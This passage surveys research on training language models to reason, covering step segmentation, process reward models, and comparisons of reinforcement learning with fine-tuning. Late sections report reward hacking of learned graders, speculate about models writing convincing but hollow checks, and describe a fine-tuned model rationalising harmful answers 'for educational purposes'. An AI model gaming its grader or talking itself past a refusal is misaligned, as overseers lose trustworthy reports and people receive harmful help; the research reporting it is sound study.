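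Loss masking prevented much of the damage. Twist and colleagues included an empty block but left it out of the loss, so the model was not trained to leave it empty. This preserved far more traces in three of the models and still let them learn chemistry. Adding traces written by another model often worked even better, but it failed badly with Olmo-3-7B, which then completed its reasoning on only 22% of the arithmetic problems.

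Twist and colleagues measured only whether a complete trace was present, and a complete trace can still be wrong or contain no checks. Their result does support the earlier concern that fine-tuning on clean solutions could make a model less likely to use what it already knows, because a model that stops writing the trace also loses the checks and corrections it would have made there.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) adds that this damage can stay hidden until someone trains the model again. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 579 of its own correct solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 different solutions, once each. Both copies solved the same problems afterwards, but a later round of fine-tuning suppressed reasoning more in the copy trained on repeated solutions. The model no longer reasoned unprompted, although it still could. Collections of expert solutions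 are especially likely to be repeated in training because they are so small. Du and colleagues, for example, trained on each of their 50 solutions 50 times.

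## Step size: what counts as a step, and how it affects step-by-step grading of models

Methods such as SPLICE and InT repair a solution one step at a time. Solutions don't have their steps marked, so researchers have to decide where each step begins and ends, and that choice can change the grade.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

The usual rule is to start a new step at every line break or sentence end, according to *PDCR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about images. Some developers instead train a model to write labels such as "Step 1:". *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) instructs the model to put tags around each step. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) cuts the text at words such as "however", "so" and "wait". *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) mentions cutting wherever the model's next-token prediction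 was uncertain. Under that rule, a model that is good at algebra would probably have longer algebra steps than one that is weak at it.

Suppose a model solving 1/x + 1/y = 1/6 writes this line:

> Clearing the fractions and factoring gives (x − 6)(y − 6) = 6.

The number on the right should be 36, so a grader would mark the line wrong. But the model could have spread the same reasoning over four lines:

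| Line | Grade |
|---|---|
| Multiplying by 6xy gives 6y + 6x = xy. | Right |
| Rearranging gives xy − 6x − 6y = 0. | Right |
| Adding 36 to both sides gives xy − 6x − 6y + 36 = 6. | Wrong |
| Factoring the left side gives (x − 6)(y − 6) = 6. | Follows from the line above, but false |

The short version has no correct steps. The long one has two, and its grades show exactly where the mistake is.

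A line that combines several inferences is more likely to contain a mistake than a line with only one. If a line combines four inferences that are each 95% reliable, and mistakes are independent, the whole line will be right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A "wrong" label on that line doesn't identify which inference failed, and the first failure is almost equally likely to be any of the four.

If a solution has 20 inferences, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole solution has a 36% chance of being correct, whether it is written in 20 lines or five. But the expected share of correct lines is 95% with one inference per line and 81% with four. Researchers therefore can't fairly compare the share of correct steps in two sets of solutions that are divided into steps differently.

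Merging steps can also hide a gap. All nine pairs in the clean solution are correct, but the solution doesn't explain why negative factors are ruled out. If the author had to write "there are no other pairs" as a separate step, a grader would be more likely to ask why and notice the missing argument.

### Process supervision and PRM800K

Process supervision is training that uses a judgment on each step of a solution, whereas outcome supervision uses only the final answer. Human judgments are expensive, so developers use a limited number of them to train a process reward model, which then scores each step of new solutions. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* defines a process reward model as a function that divides a text into segments and gives each a score. Under this definition, an outcome grader is the special case in which the whole solution is one step.

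*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, an influential early collection of step grades. The OpenAI researchers first fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 to put each step on its own line. People then graded about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of its solutions, usually stopping at the first bad step in each.

A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, and neutral if it was correct but made none. Everything else was negative, including calculations that a labeller couldn't check easily. The instructions allowed about 30 seconds per step and no pencil and paper, so the grade for the jump to (x − 6)(y − 6) = 36 might depend on whether the labeller can expand brackets mentally. A sensible attempt that turned out not to work could still be positive, because the researchers wanted models to learn to recover.

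Solutions could also stall when steps were very small. In an early phase, labellers graded several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model on step-by-step grades and used it to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. It picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

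Those two reward models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both methods. The researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so these results don't show whether step grades make a model better at writing solutions.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" scores a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, which slightly favours solutions with fewer steps. If every step scores 98%, a 10-step solution scores 82% and a 40-step one 45%, even if the longer one is the same argument with the algebra written out. Choosing solutions by their lowest step score instead gave 77.6% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the product, so the bias did little harm in this experiment. It could matter more when comparing terse expert solutions with detailed ones.

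The reward model also missed some mistakes in compact lines. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The solution gives five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice chose, and he can return either one. The reward model accepted the line even though it left out this step.

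### Finding the first mistake

Grading only up to the first mistake avoids having to judge the last line in the example above, which follows correctly from a false one. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or report that every step is correct. It counts a missing justification as an error if the omission affects whether the solution is valid.

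The score combines a, the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first mistake, with b, the share of sound solutions that it passes:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that passes every solution finds no mistakes, so it scores 0. A model that finds the first mistake in 60% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of sound ones scores 72%. The test therefore penalises false alarms, unlike most of the experiments on students.

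ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, mostly from competitions. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, in early results, process reward models performed poorly on problems harder than the standard ones and often did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested a method that estimates whether the solution so far is still valid. The method scored 9.2% higher than an ordinary process reward model trained in the same set-up. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had far more step-level training data, still scored best overall, while a reward model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly. Reliable grades for individual steps therefore still seem to matter for locating mistakes.

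*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) finds no principled method for deciding where a thought begins and ends. A line break can fall in the middle of a thought, and the reward model may then mark down the correct half-thought. The survey suggests letting models learn where to place step boundaries.

Better step boundaries may not be enough to make step-by-step grading work. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried splitting reasoning into steps at sentences, line breaks and tags, combined with several ways of scoring the steps. None of the combinations helped models learn at any of the three sizes tested. A reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra also looked very different from one for logic.

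*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that models can learn to exploit weaknesses in a process reward model, which is a learned grader of individual steps, and proposes using programs to check each operation instead. This works when every operation has a defined kind of input and output, but the lines of an expert's solution usually don't.

### Does the grader notice missing steps?

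In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) deleted steps from solutions that a process reward model had passed. The published figures don't measure whether the reward model notices the gaps.

The researchers studied how access to a Python interpreter changes the mathematical reasoning of seven models, each of which solved the same problems with and without it. They took pairs in which the reward model had passed both solutions, randomly deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps, and had the reward model grade the shortened versions. The average results were 0.89, 0.86 and 0.81, respectively.

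These figures are the share of pairs in which the two shortened solutions got the same verdict, whether both passed or both failed. With 20% of the steps removed, the verdicts differed in 19% of pairs. The share of shortened solutions that failed could have been anywhere from 9.5%, if both passed in all the other pairs, to 90.5%, if both failed in all of them. The result therefore fits a grader that misses nearly every gap as well as one that catches nearly every gap.

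Fatahi Bayat and colleagues wanted to know whether their comparison between the two kinds of solution was stable, and agreement is a reasonable measure of that. To test gap detection, they would have needed to report how many shortened solutions failed and whether the score dropped at the line after the gap. Random deletion is also a crude way to create gaps, because it can remove a line that no reader needs.

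They do argue that step-by-step grading can overlook shortcuts, since the remaining lines may all be correct. To look for gaps more directly, they had GPT-5 divide a reference solution into the smallest self-contained claims and list those missing from a model's solution. Even solutions with the right final answer lacked an average of 46% of these claims without the tool and 49% with it. Some of the missing claims are not gaps, because a solution that takes another valid route will lack many of the reference's steps.

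The reward model's scores also depended on which model wrote the solution. Among solutions with correct answers and no tool use, those from GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0% and those from GPT-5 scored 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. The researchers point to other work in which reward models struggled with long, complex reasoning. A low score may therefore mean that the steps were too hard for the reward model to judge.

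### Filling in thought leaps

*Mind the Gap* (Xu et al., 2025) calls a missing step a "thought leap". It defines a leap as a move between two neighbouring steps that is not detailed enough or not logically sound, so the solution needs something in between.

To measure the harm, they deleted steps at random from a large collection of solutions and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the edited solutions. They tested the model on school word problems every ten updates, up to 200 updates.

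| Training solutions | Accuracy after 200 updates | Best accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| One step deleted | 62.8% | 66.6% |
| Two steps deleted | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| Three steps deleted | 39.8% | 48.4% |
| Only the final step kept | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Xu and colleagues report that three missing steps lowered accuracy by almost 28 percentage points, measured after the last training update. Accuracy in that condition swung between 27% and 48% during the second half of training, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. Still, the harm clearly grew with the size of the gap, from modest to large.

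They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, CoT-Bridge, to find gaps and fill them. Its training examples were detailed solutions with one to three steps removed, plus some complete solutions so that it would learn when to add nothing. On new examples of this kind, it found 78% of the gaps, and 78% of the places it flagged were real gaps. A general Qwen model ten times larger, without this training, scored about 34% on both measures. Like the weaker physics students, a model may be able to supply a step but fail to detect that it is missing.

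These gaps were artificial, made by deleting steps from the original solutions. CoT-Bridge could miss more of the gaps that experts leave, because an expert may omit a consideration that few solutions ever mention.

Xu and colleagues also used it to expand NuminaMath-CoT, the collection of short solutions that had made a stronger model worse in Li and colleagues' experiment. Llama averaged 49.7% on six mathematics tests when trained on the expanded version, up from 43.9% with the original. Nearly half of that gain came from one test with only 40 problems, and the average gain on the other five was 3.9 points.

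The new steps helped more when they filled the gaps that CoT-Bridge had found. A small Qwen model specialised in mathematics scored 52.9% after training on the original solutions, 53.5% with the new steps inserted at random places, and 56.3% with them in those gaps.

About 2% of the insertions came at the end of a solution, where they checked or summarised the result. Leaving those out lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 3.0 points, almost as much as leaving out the insertions in the middle, which made up 56% of the total. Final checks might be unusually valuable, but it is at least as likely that accuracy varies by a few points between training runs. In the other collection the researchers expanded, leaving out the final insertions lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

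### Asking a teacher about each step

CoT-Bridge mostly leaves the existing steps as they are and adds others between them. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) expands the steps themselves. A strong teacher model first writes a short step-by-step solution. The researchers then query it separately about each step. Every query includes the problem and the whole short solution, but not the teacher's explanations of the other steps.

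The teacher has to derive the step from the problem before comparing it with the short version, and then look for missing conditions or cases. If the short answer to √((x − 1)²) = 2 is x = 3, a teacher that only has to explain that answer could substitute 3 and stop, while one that has to cover every case should also find x = −1. Asking the teacher to cover every case for the divisors of 36 might similarly produce the argument about negative factors.

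The researchers combine the explanations, remove contradictory solutions and fine-tune a smaller model on the rest. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

| Student and test | Before training | One explanation of the whole solution | Separate explanation of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
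| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 70.9% | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 55.4% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.2% | 88.7% | 90.1% |

The method beat three published alternatives in 14 of 16 comparisons across two teachers, two students and four tests, two of them on programming. It also uses many more teacher calls and explicitly requests checks and corrections, so smaller steps may be only part of the reason it did better. Like DAIL, it needs a capable model to expand the solutions. The experiments started from the teacher's own short solutions, so they don't show how well the method would work on a human expert's.

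Splitting the steps again added little. Explanations of sub-steps raised a student's chance of completing a step correctly only slightly more than explanations of steps did. The researchers suggest that the teacher had run out of useful things to add.

### Skipping steps

Other researchers improve solutions by removing steps. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took solutions that reached the right answer and tested each step in turn. They replaced the step, had a model continue from there several times, and dropped the original step if the continuations usually still reached the right answer. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-72B, where each blank line starts a new step.

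| Problems | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Harder competition problems (AIME) | 12.5 | 12.3 |

The model could do without three-quarters of its steps on the easiest problems but almost none on the hardest. Accuracy rose in all three cases, but the procedure used the known answers, so this doesn't show how well the model would do on new problems. The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models on 1,229 shortened solutions, and report that such training shortened reasoning without making it less accurate. Models can therefore learn to skip at least the steps they don't need.

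The steps a model needs probably depend on its ability as well as on the problem. In the *Stepwise-Querying* experiments, Llama started weaker than Qwen on every test. Replacing a single explanation with separate explanations of each step helped Llama more than Qwen in seven of the eight combinations of teacher and test. This resembles the expertise reversal effect in people, but two student models are too few to establish a pattern, and Qwen had less room to improve on the easier tests. A better experiment would train models of many sizes on the same solutions at several levels of detail.

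A grader may need a step to locate a mistake even if a strong model can safely skip it. Developers may therefore want short solutions for training a strong model and more detailed ones for checking its work.

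## Comparisons of reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on demonstrations

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only final answers to compare with the model's own attempts, not written solutions. A model trained this way can learn to check its work more often, even if nobody has shown it a solution that contains a check.

### How a reward can strengthen checking

Suppose the problem is to count the integer solutions of 1/x + 1/y = 1/6, positive or negative. A model that factors the equation and counts every pair of factors of 36 will answer 18. If it also substitutes each pair back into the original equation, it will find that x = y = 0 doesn't work and answer 17.

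Now suppose the model makes 16 attempts. Eight include the substitution, and six of those are right. Of the eight without it, only two are right. A widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gives each attempt a weight,

A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Half the attempts are right, so r̄ and s are both 0.5, and the weights are +1 for right attempts and −1 for wrong ones. Training makes attempts with positive weights more probable and the others less probable. The attempts with the substitution have a total weight of 6 − 2 = 4 and those without it have −4, so the model learns to substitute more often.

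Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, point out that the positive half of this process is equivalent to fine-tuning on the model's own successes instead of expert solutions. These successes are unedited, so if the model reached 17 after a false start, the false start stays in. The model also practises continuing from its own mistakes. Clean solutions don't provide this practice, which is their weakness according to the compounding-error argument.

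A check increases the reward only if it affects the final answer. In the original question about positive solutions, ruling out negative factors would earn no extra reward. Every token in a successful attempt also gets the same weight, so training can reinforce pointless remarks along with useful ones.

### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format.

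DeepSeek's researchers at first avoided human-written reasoning because they thought that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored, and that human answers often leave out reflection and verification. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it reflected on its work and tried alternatives more often. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

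The paper prints part of one trace as an "aha moment". The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares twice and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0. Later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again. The equation was correct and could have led to the answer, because the left side factors into (x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a). The restart begins with the same squaring step, and the printed trace stops soon afterwards, so the example doesn't show that the interruption helped.

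R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The researchers trained the second model, R1, on a few thousand example traces before reinforcement learning. They describe the motive as mainly "product-driven", because users preferred reasoning in the first person. R1-Zero generated the original traces, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. People rewrote some in a conversational style, and a language model restyled the rest to match. The researchers preferred traces with reflection and verification, so some of R1's visible self-checking reflects their choice of examples.

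After training on these examples, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues blame the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and later stages to 79.8%. These results don't test their concern about human-written solutions, because the reasoning in the examples came from a model.

R1-Zero had trained on examples of checking before reinforcement learning began. Guo and colleagues report that its pretraining text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened behavior the model had already learned.

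### Habits a model needs beforehand

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, the number game from the puzzle experiments. They gave the same reinforcement learning to two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

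The researchers looked for four habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before the training, Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed Llama's habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces that showed chosen habits, and briefly fine-tuned Llama on them. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. When the traces were the same length but filled with placeholder tokens, Llama reached only about 30% to 35% accuracy, so the habits mattered and length alone didn't help. Traces with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones.

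When the traces displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened the two that were useful in this game, backtracking and verification, and reduced the other two.

In a second experiment, Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that verification and backtracking were rare. They selected one set of documents that contained such habits and another that had almost none. A model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each. Llama matched Qwen after further pretraining on the first set followed by reinforcement learning, but it improved only a little after the same training with the second set.

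Existing mathematical writing therefore contains useful examples of checking, but developers have to search for them. The researchers tested the results only on Countdown, where a wrong total is easy to notice. A model may need more than these habits to find a missing case in a proof.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) express a common view of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, note that the comparison in that paper used synthetic tasks and demonstrations without long reasoning traces. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about fine-tuning on traces that include checks and fresh starts.

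Woodward and colleagues did use such traces. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 easy quantum field theory problems written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One version learned by reinforcement learning from its own attempts, and the other learned from traces by Qwen3-30B-A3B that had reached the right answer. People wrote none of the demonstrations. The table shows average accuracy on a single attempt.

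| Test problems | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, easy | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Synthetic, medium | 26.7% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Synthetic, hard | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Adapted from textbooks and courses | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| Adapted from physics preprints | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| TPBench, a private physics test | 25.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |

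Fine-tuning did better on the easy and medium problems, which resembled the training data, and reinforcement learning did better on problems written by people. The gap on TPBench is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two human-written sets support the usual view.

The choice of teacher made a large difference. With traces from two bigger models, fine-tuning reached only 50.4% and 47.3% on the easy problems, below reinforcement learning. The best teacher was the weakest of the three at solving these problems. Woodward and colleagues suspect that its traces worked best because they most resembled the student's own reasoning. The researchers used scores on the easy test set to choose both the teacher and the final reinforcement-learning model, so both results in that row may be slightly too high.

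### Where the model backtracked

The researchers also counted phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake" in 8,000 traces from each model.

| Backtracks per trace | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Incorrect attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

Reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking almost unchanged, but a larger share of it occurred in successful attempts. Woodward and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards productive self-correction.

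Part of the shift could be because the model solved more of the harder problems after training, and these probably need more backtracking. But for this to explain the whole shift, the newly successful attempts would have to average about 41 backtracks, well above the 31.4 in the original model's failures. So the way the model used backtracking probably changed too.

Fine-tuning reduced backtracking everywhere, but the fine-tuned model solved more of the easy problems than any other model. It may have needed fewer corrections because it made fewer mistakes, or it may have learned to correct itself in words that weren't on the phrase list. Its traces were longer on average than the original model's.

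The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it backtracked often before either kind of training. The study can therefore show only how further training changes backtracking, not how it begins.

The remaining failures are another reason for caution. On the ten problems where both methods helped most, major factual errors fell from 0.55 per failed attempt to 0.28 with reinforcement learning and 0.32 with fine-tuning, but mathematical errors rose from 0.50 to 0.64 and 0.60, respectively. The models had not necessarily become worse at algebra, because far fewer attempts failed after training and those that still did may have been on harder problems. However, neither method taught the model to catch all the slips that a good check should find.

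### The same questions with different solutions

Ren and colleagues give the closest comparison with human-written solutions. They trained a pretrained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 mathematics questions in several ways. The table combines results from two of their experiments and, for reinforcement learning, shows the better of the two reward schemes they tried.

| Training | Author of the solutions | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Coding | MMLU-Pro |
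|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% |
| Short solutions | People | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 59.0% |
| Short solutions | Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 69.1% |
| Long traces, each ending in a short solution | Qwen3-32B | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | 86.6% | 19.7% | 44.0% | 70.9% |

Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on short solutions by either kind of author on all four tests, but fine-tuning on long traces did much better still. Reinforcement learning is therefore not always better than fine-tuning on demonstrations. The results are also consistent with the earlier failures of direct fine-tuning on expert solutions.

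Ren and colleagues warn against treating this as a general ranking. The two methods used the same number of training updates but different amounts of computation, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to the design of the reward. The long traces also came from a larger model that already reasoned this way, while reinforcement learning started from the smaller model's own attempts. The human solutions were of mixed quality, and some were missing steps, so we can't infer from their poor results how well complete and careful ones would work.

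Other skills often got worse before they improved. With the long traces, coding accuracy fell from 37.5% to 14.8% after 20 updates, then rose to 55.1% by update 640. Researchers who stopped early could conclude that fine-tuning on mathematics damages other skills. Models trained on the human solutions showed little or no recovery, even with longer training.

The model's prior ability mattered too. The same long traces left a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly worse on the AIME, at 5.0% compared with 5.7%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, even long traces for Countdown raised the AIME score to 41.7%, more than twice the score after short model-written solutions to real mathematics problems. Countdown traces teach little mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model had probably learned to search and check. But they raised the score of InternLM2.5, a larger model that was weaker at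 mathematics, only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of tidying a solution. Two models tried problems repeatedly, usually seeing the previous attempt and its result. Each model then rewrote its successful answers as self-contained solutions, leaving out the earlier attempts. This is much like an expert writing up a clean solution after scratch work, except that the student and the author are the same model.

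Training on these solutions lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 84.1% to 76.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 89.1% to 81.3% for Olmo-3-7B, while GRPO raised it to 86.5% and 89.3%, respectively. The researchers had kept only rewrites with correct answers, so neither human style nor wrong answers can explain the drop. They suggest that accuracy fell because the models wrote the solutions using information they wouldn't have when solving a new problem. Training on the solutions slightly raised scores on coding and science.

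### When a check changes nothing

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) and similar studies count signs of checking in a model's text. *Critique-GRPO* gives "Let's verify this result by..." as an example of verification and counts each kind of behaviour at most once per response. This measures how many responses contain a check, but those checks may not have caught any errors.

In Ren and colleagues' study of training on long traces, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote almost no backtracking phrases on coding problems before training. After 40 updates, it wrote about 18 per 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 37.4%, practically the same as at the start. By the end of training, it used these phrases about half as often and solved 55.1% of the problems.

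The smallest model did even worse. It had learned to imitate checking but not when to stop. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

A model can also stop writing out a useful check. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen at first wrote comments on its attempts, for example that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later in training, it tried one combination after another without such comments until it found the right one. A count of verification phrases would miss comparisons with the target that the model no longer wrote out.

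Researchers can test whether a second look has any effect by checking whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues found that models shown a previous wrong answer without feedback repeated it 62.8% of the time. Feedback reduced the rate to 35.9%. The feedback was whether the answer was right and, for programming only, also included failed tests.

In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui found that models could fix errors made by others but failed to fix their own. This resembles Wu and colleagues' result on Sudoku, where a model recognised inserted errors far more often than errors made by a copy of itself. A model's ability to find mistakes in someone else's solution is therefore a poor test of whether it will recover from its own.

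Reflection can also make an answer worse. After training on long mathematical traces, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 53.7% of dangerous requests in a safety test, up from 20.0%. After training on the short model-written solutions, the rate was 23.3%. Ren and colleagues found that the model's responses often identified the danger, then justified answering with a phrase such as "for educational purposes". They suspect that the model had learned to treat its refusal as another obstacle to work around.

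### What rewards cannot teach

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in the group fails, because every reward equals the average and each attempt gets zero weight in the update. If the model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, only about 15% of groups of 16 will include a success. Woodward and colleagues' starting model was right on only 0.3% of attempts at the hard physics problems, so using GRPO directly on problems like those would probably have taught it little.

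Taking more samples helps less when the model keeps making the same mistake. On MATH-500, Chen and colleagues found that 47% of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On a programming test, more than three-quarters of failed attempts reproduced the exact output of an earlier failure. Expert solutions could be most useful in these cases, since even an incomplete one can point to an approach that the model never tries by itself.

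Many problems also lack an answer that a program can check. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their mathematics training data because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. But a missing case matters most in proofs, since the question usually states the conclusion.

Developers could use another model to grade the proofs, but the model in training may then learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, a problem called reward hacking. For this reason, Guo and colleagues avoided such graders for reasoning tasks. They used them for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

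If a grader gives credit for visible checking, a model could learn to write checks that look convincing, whether or not they find mistakes. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often the model's checks catch real mistakes before and after training.
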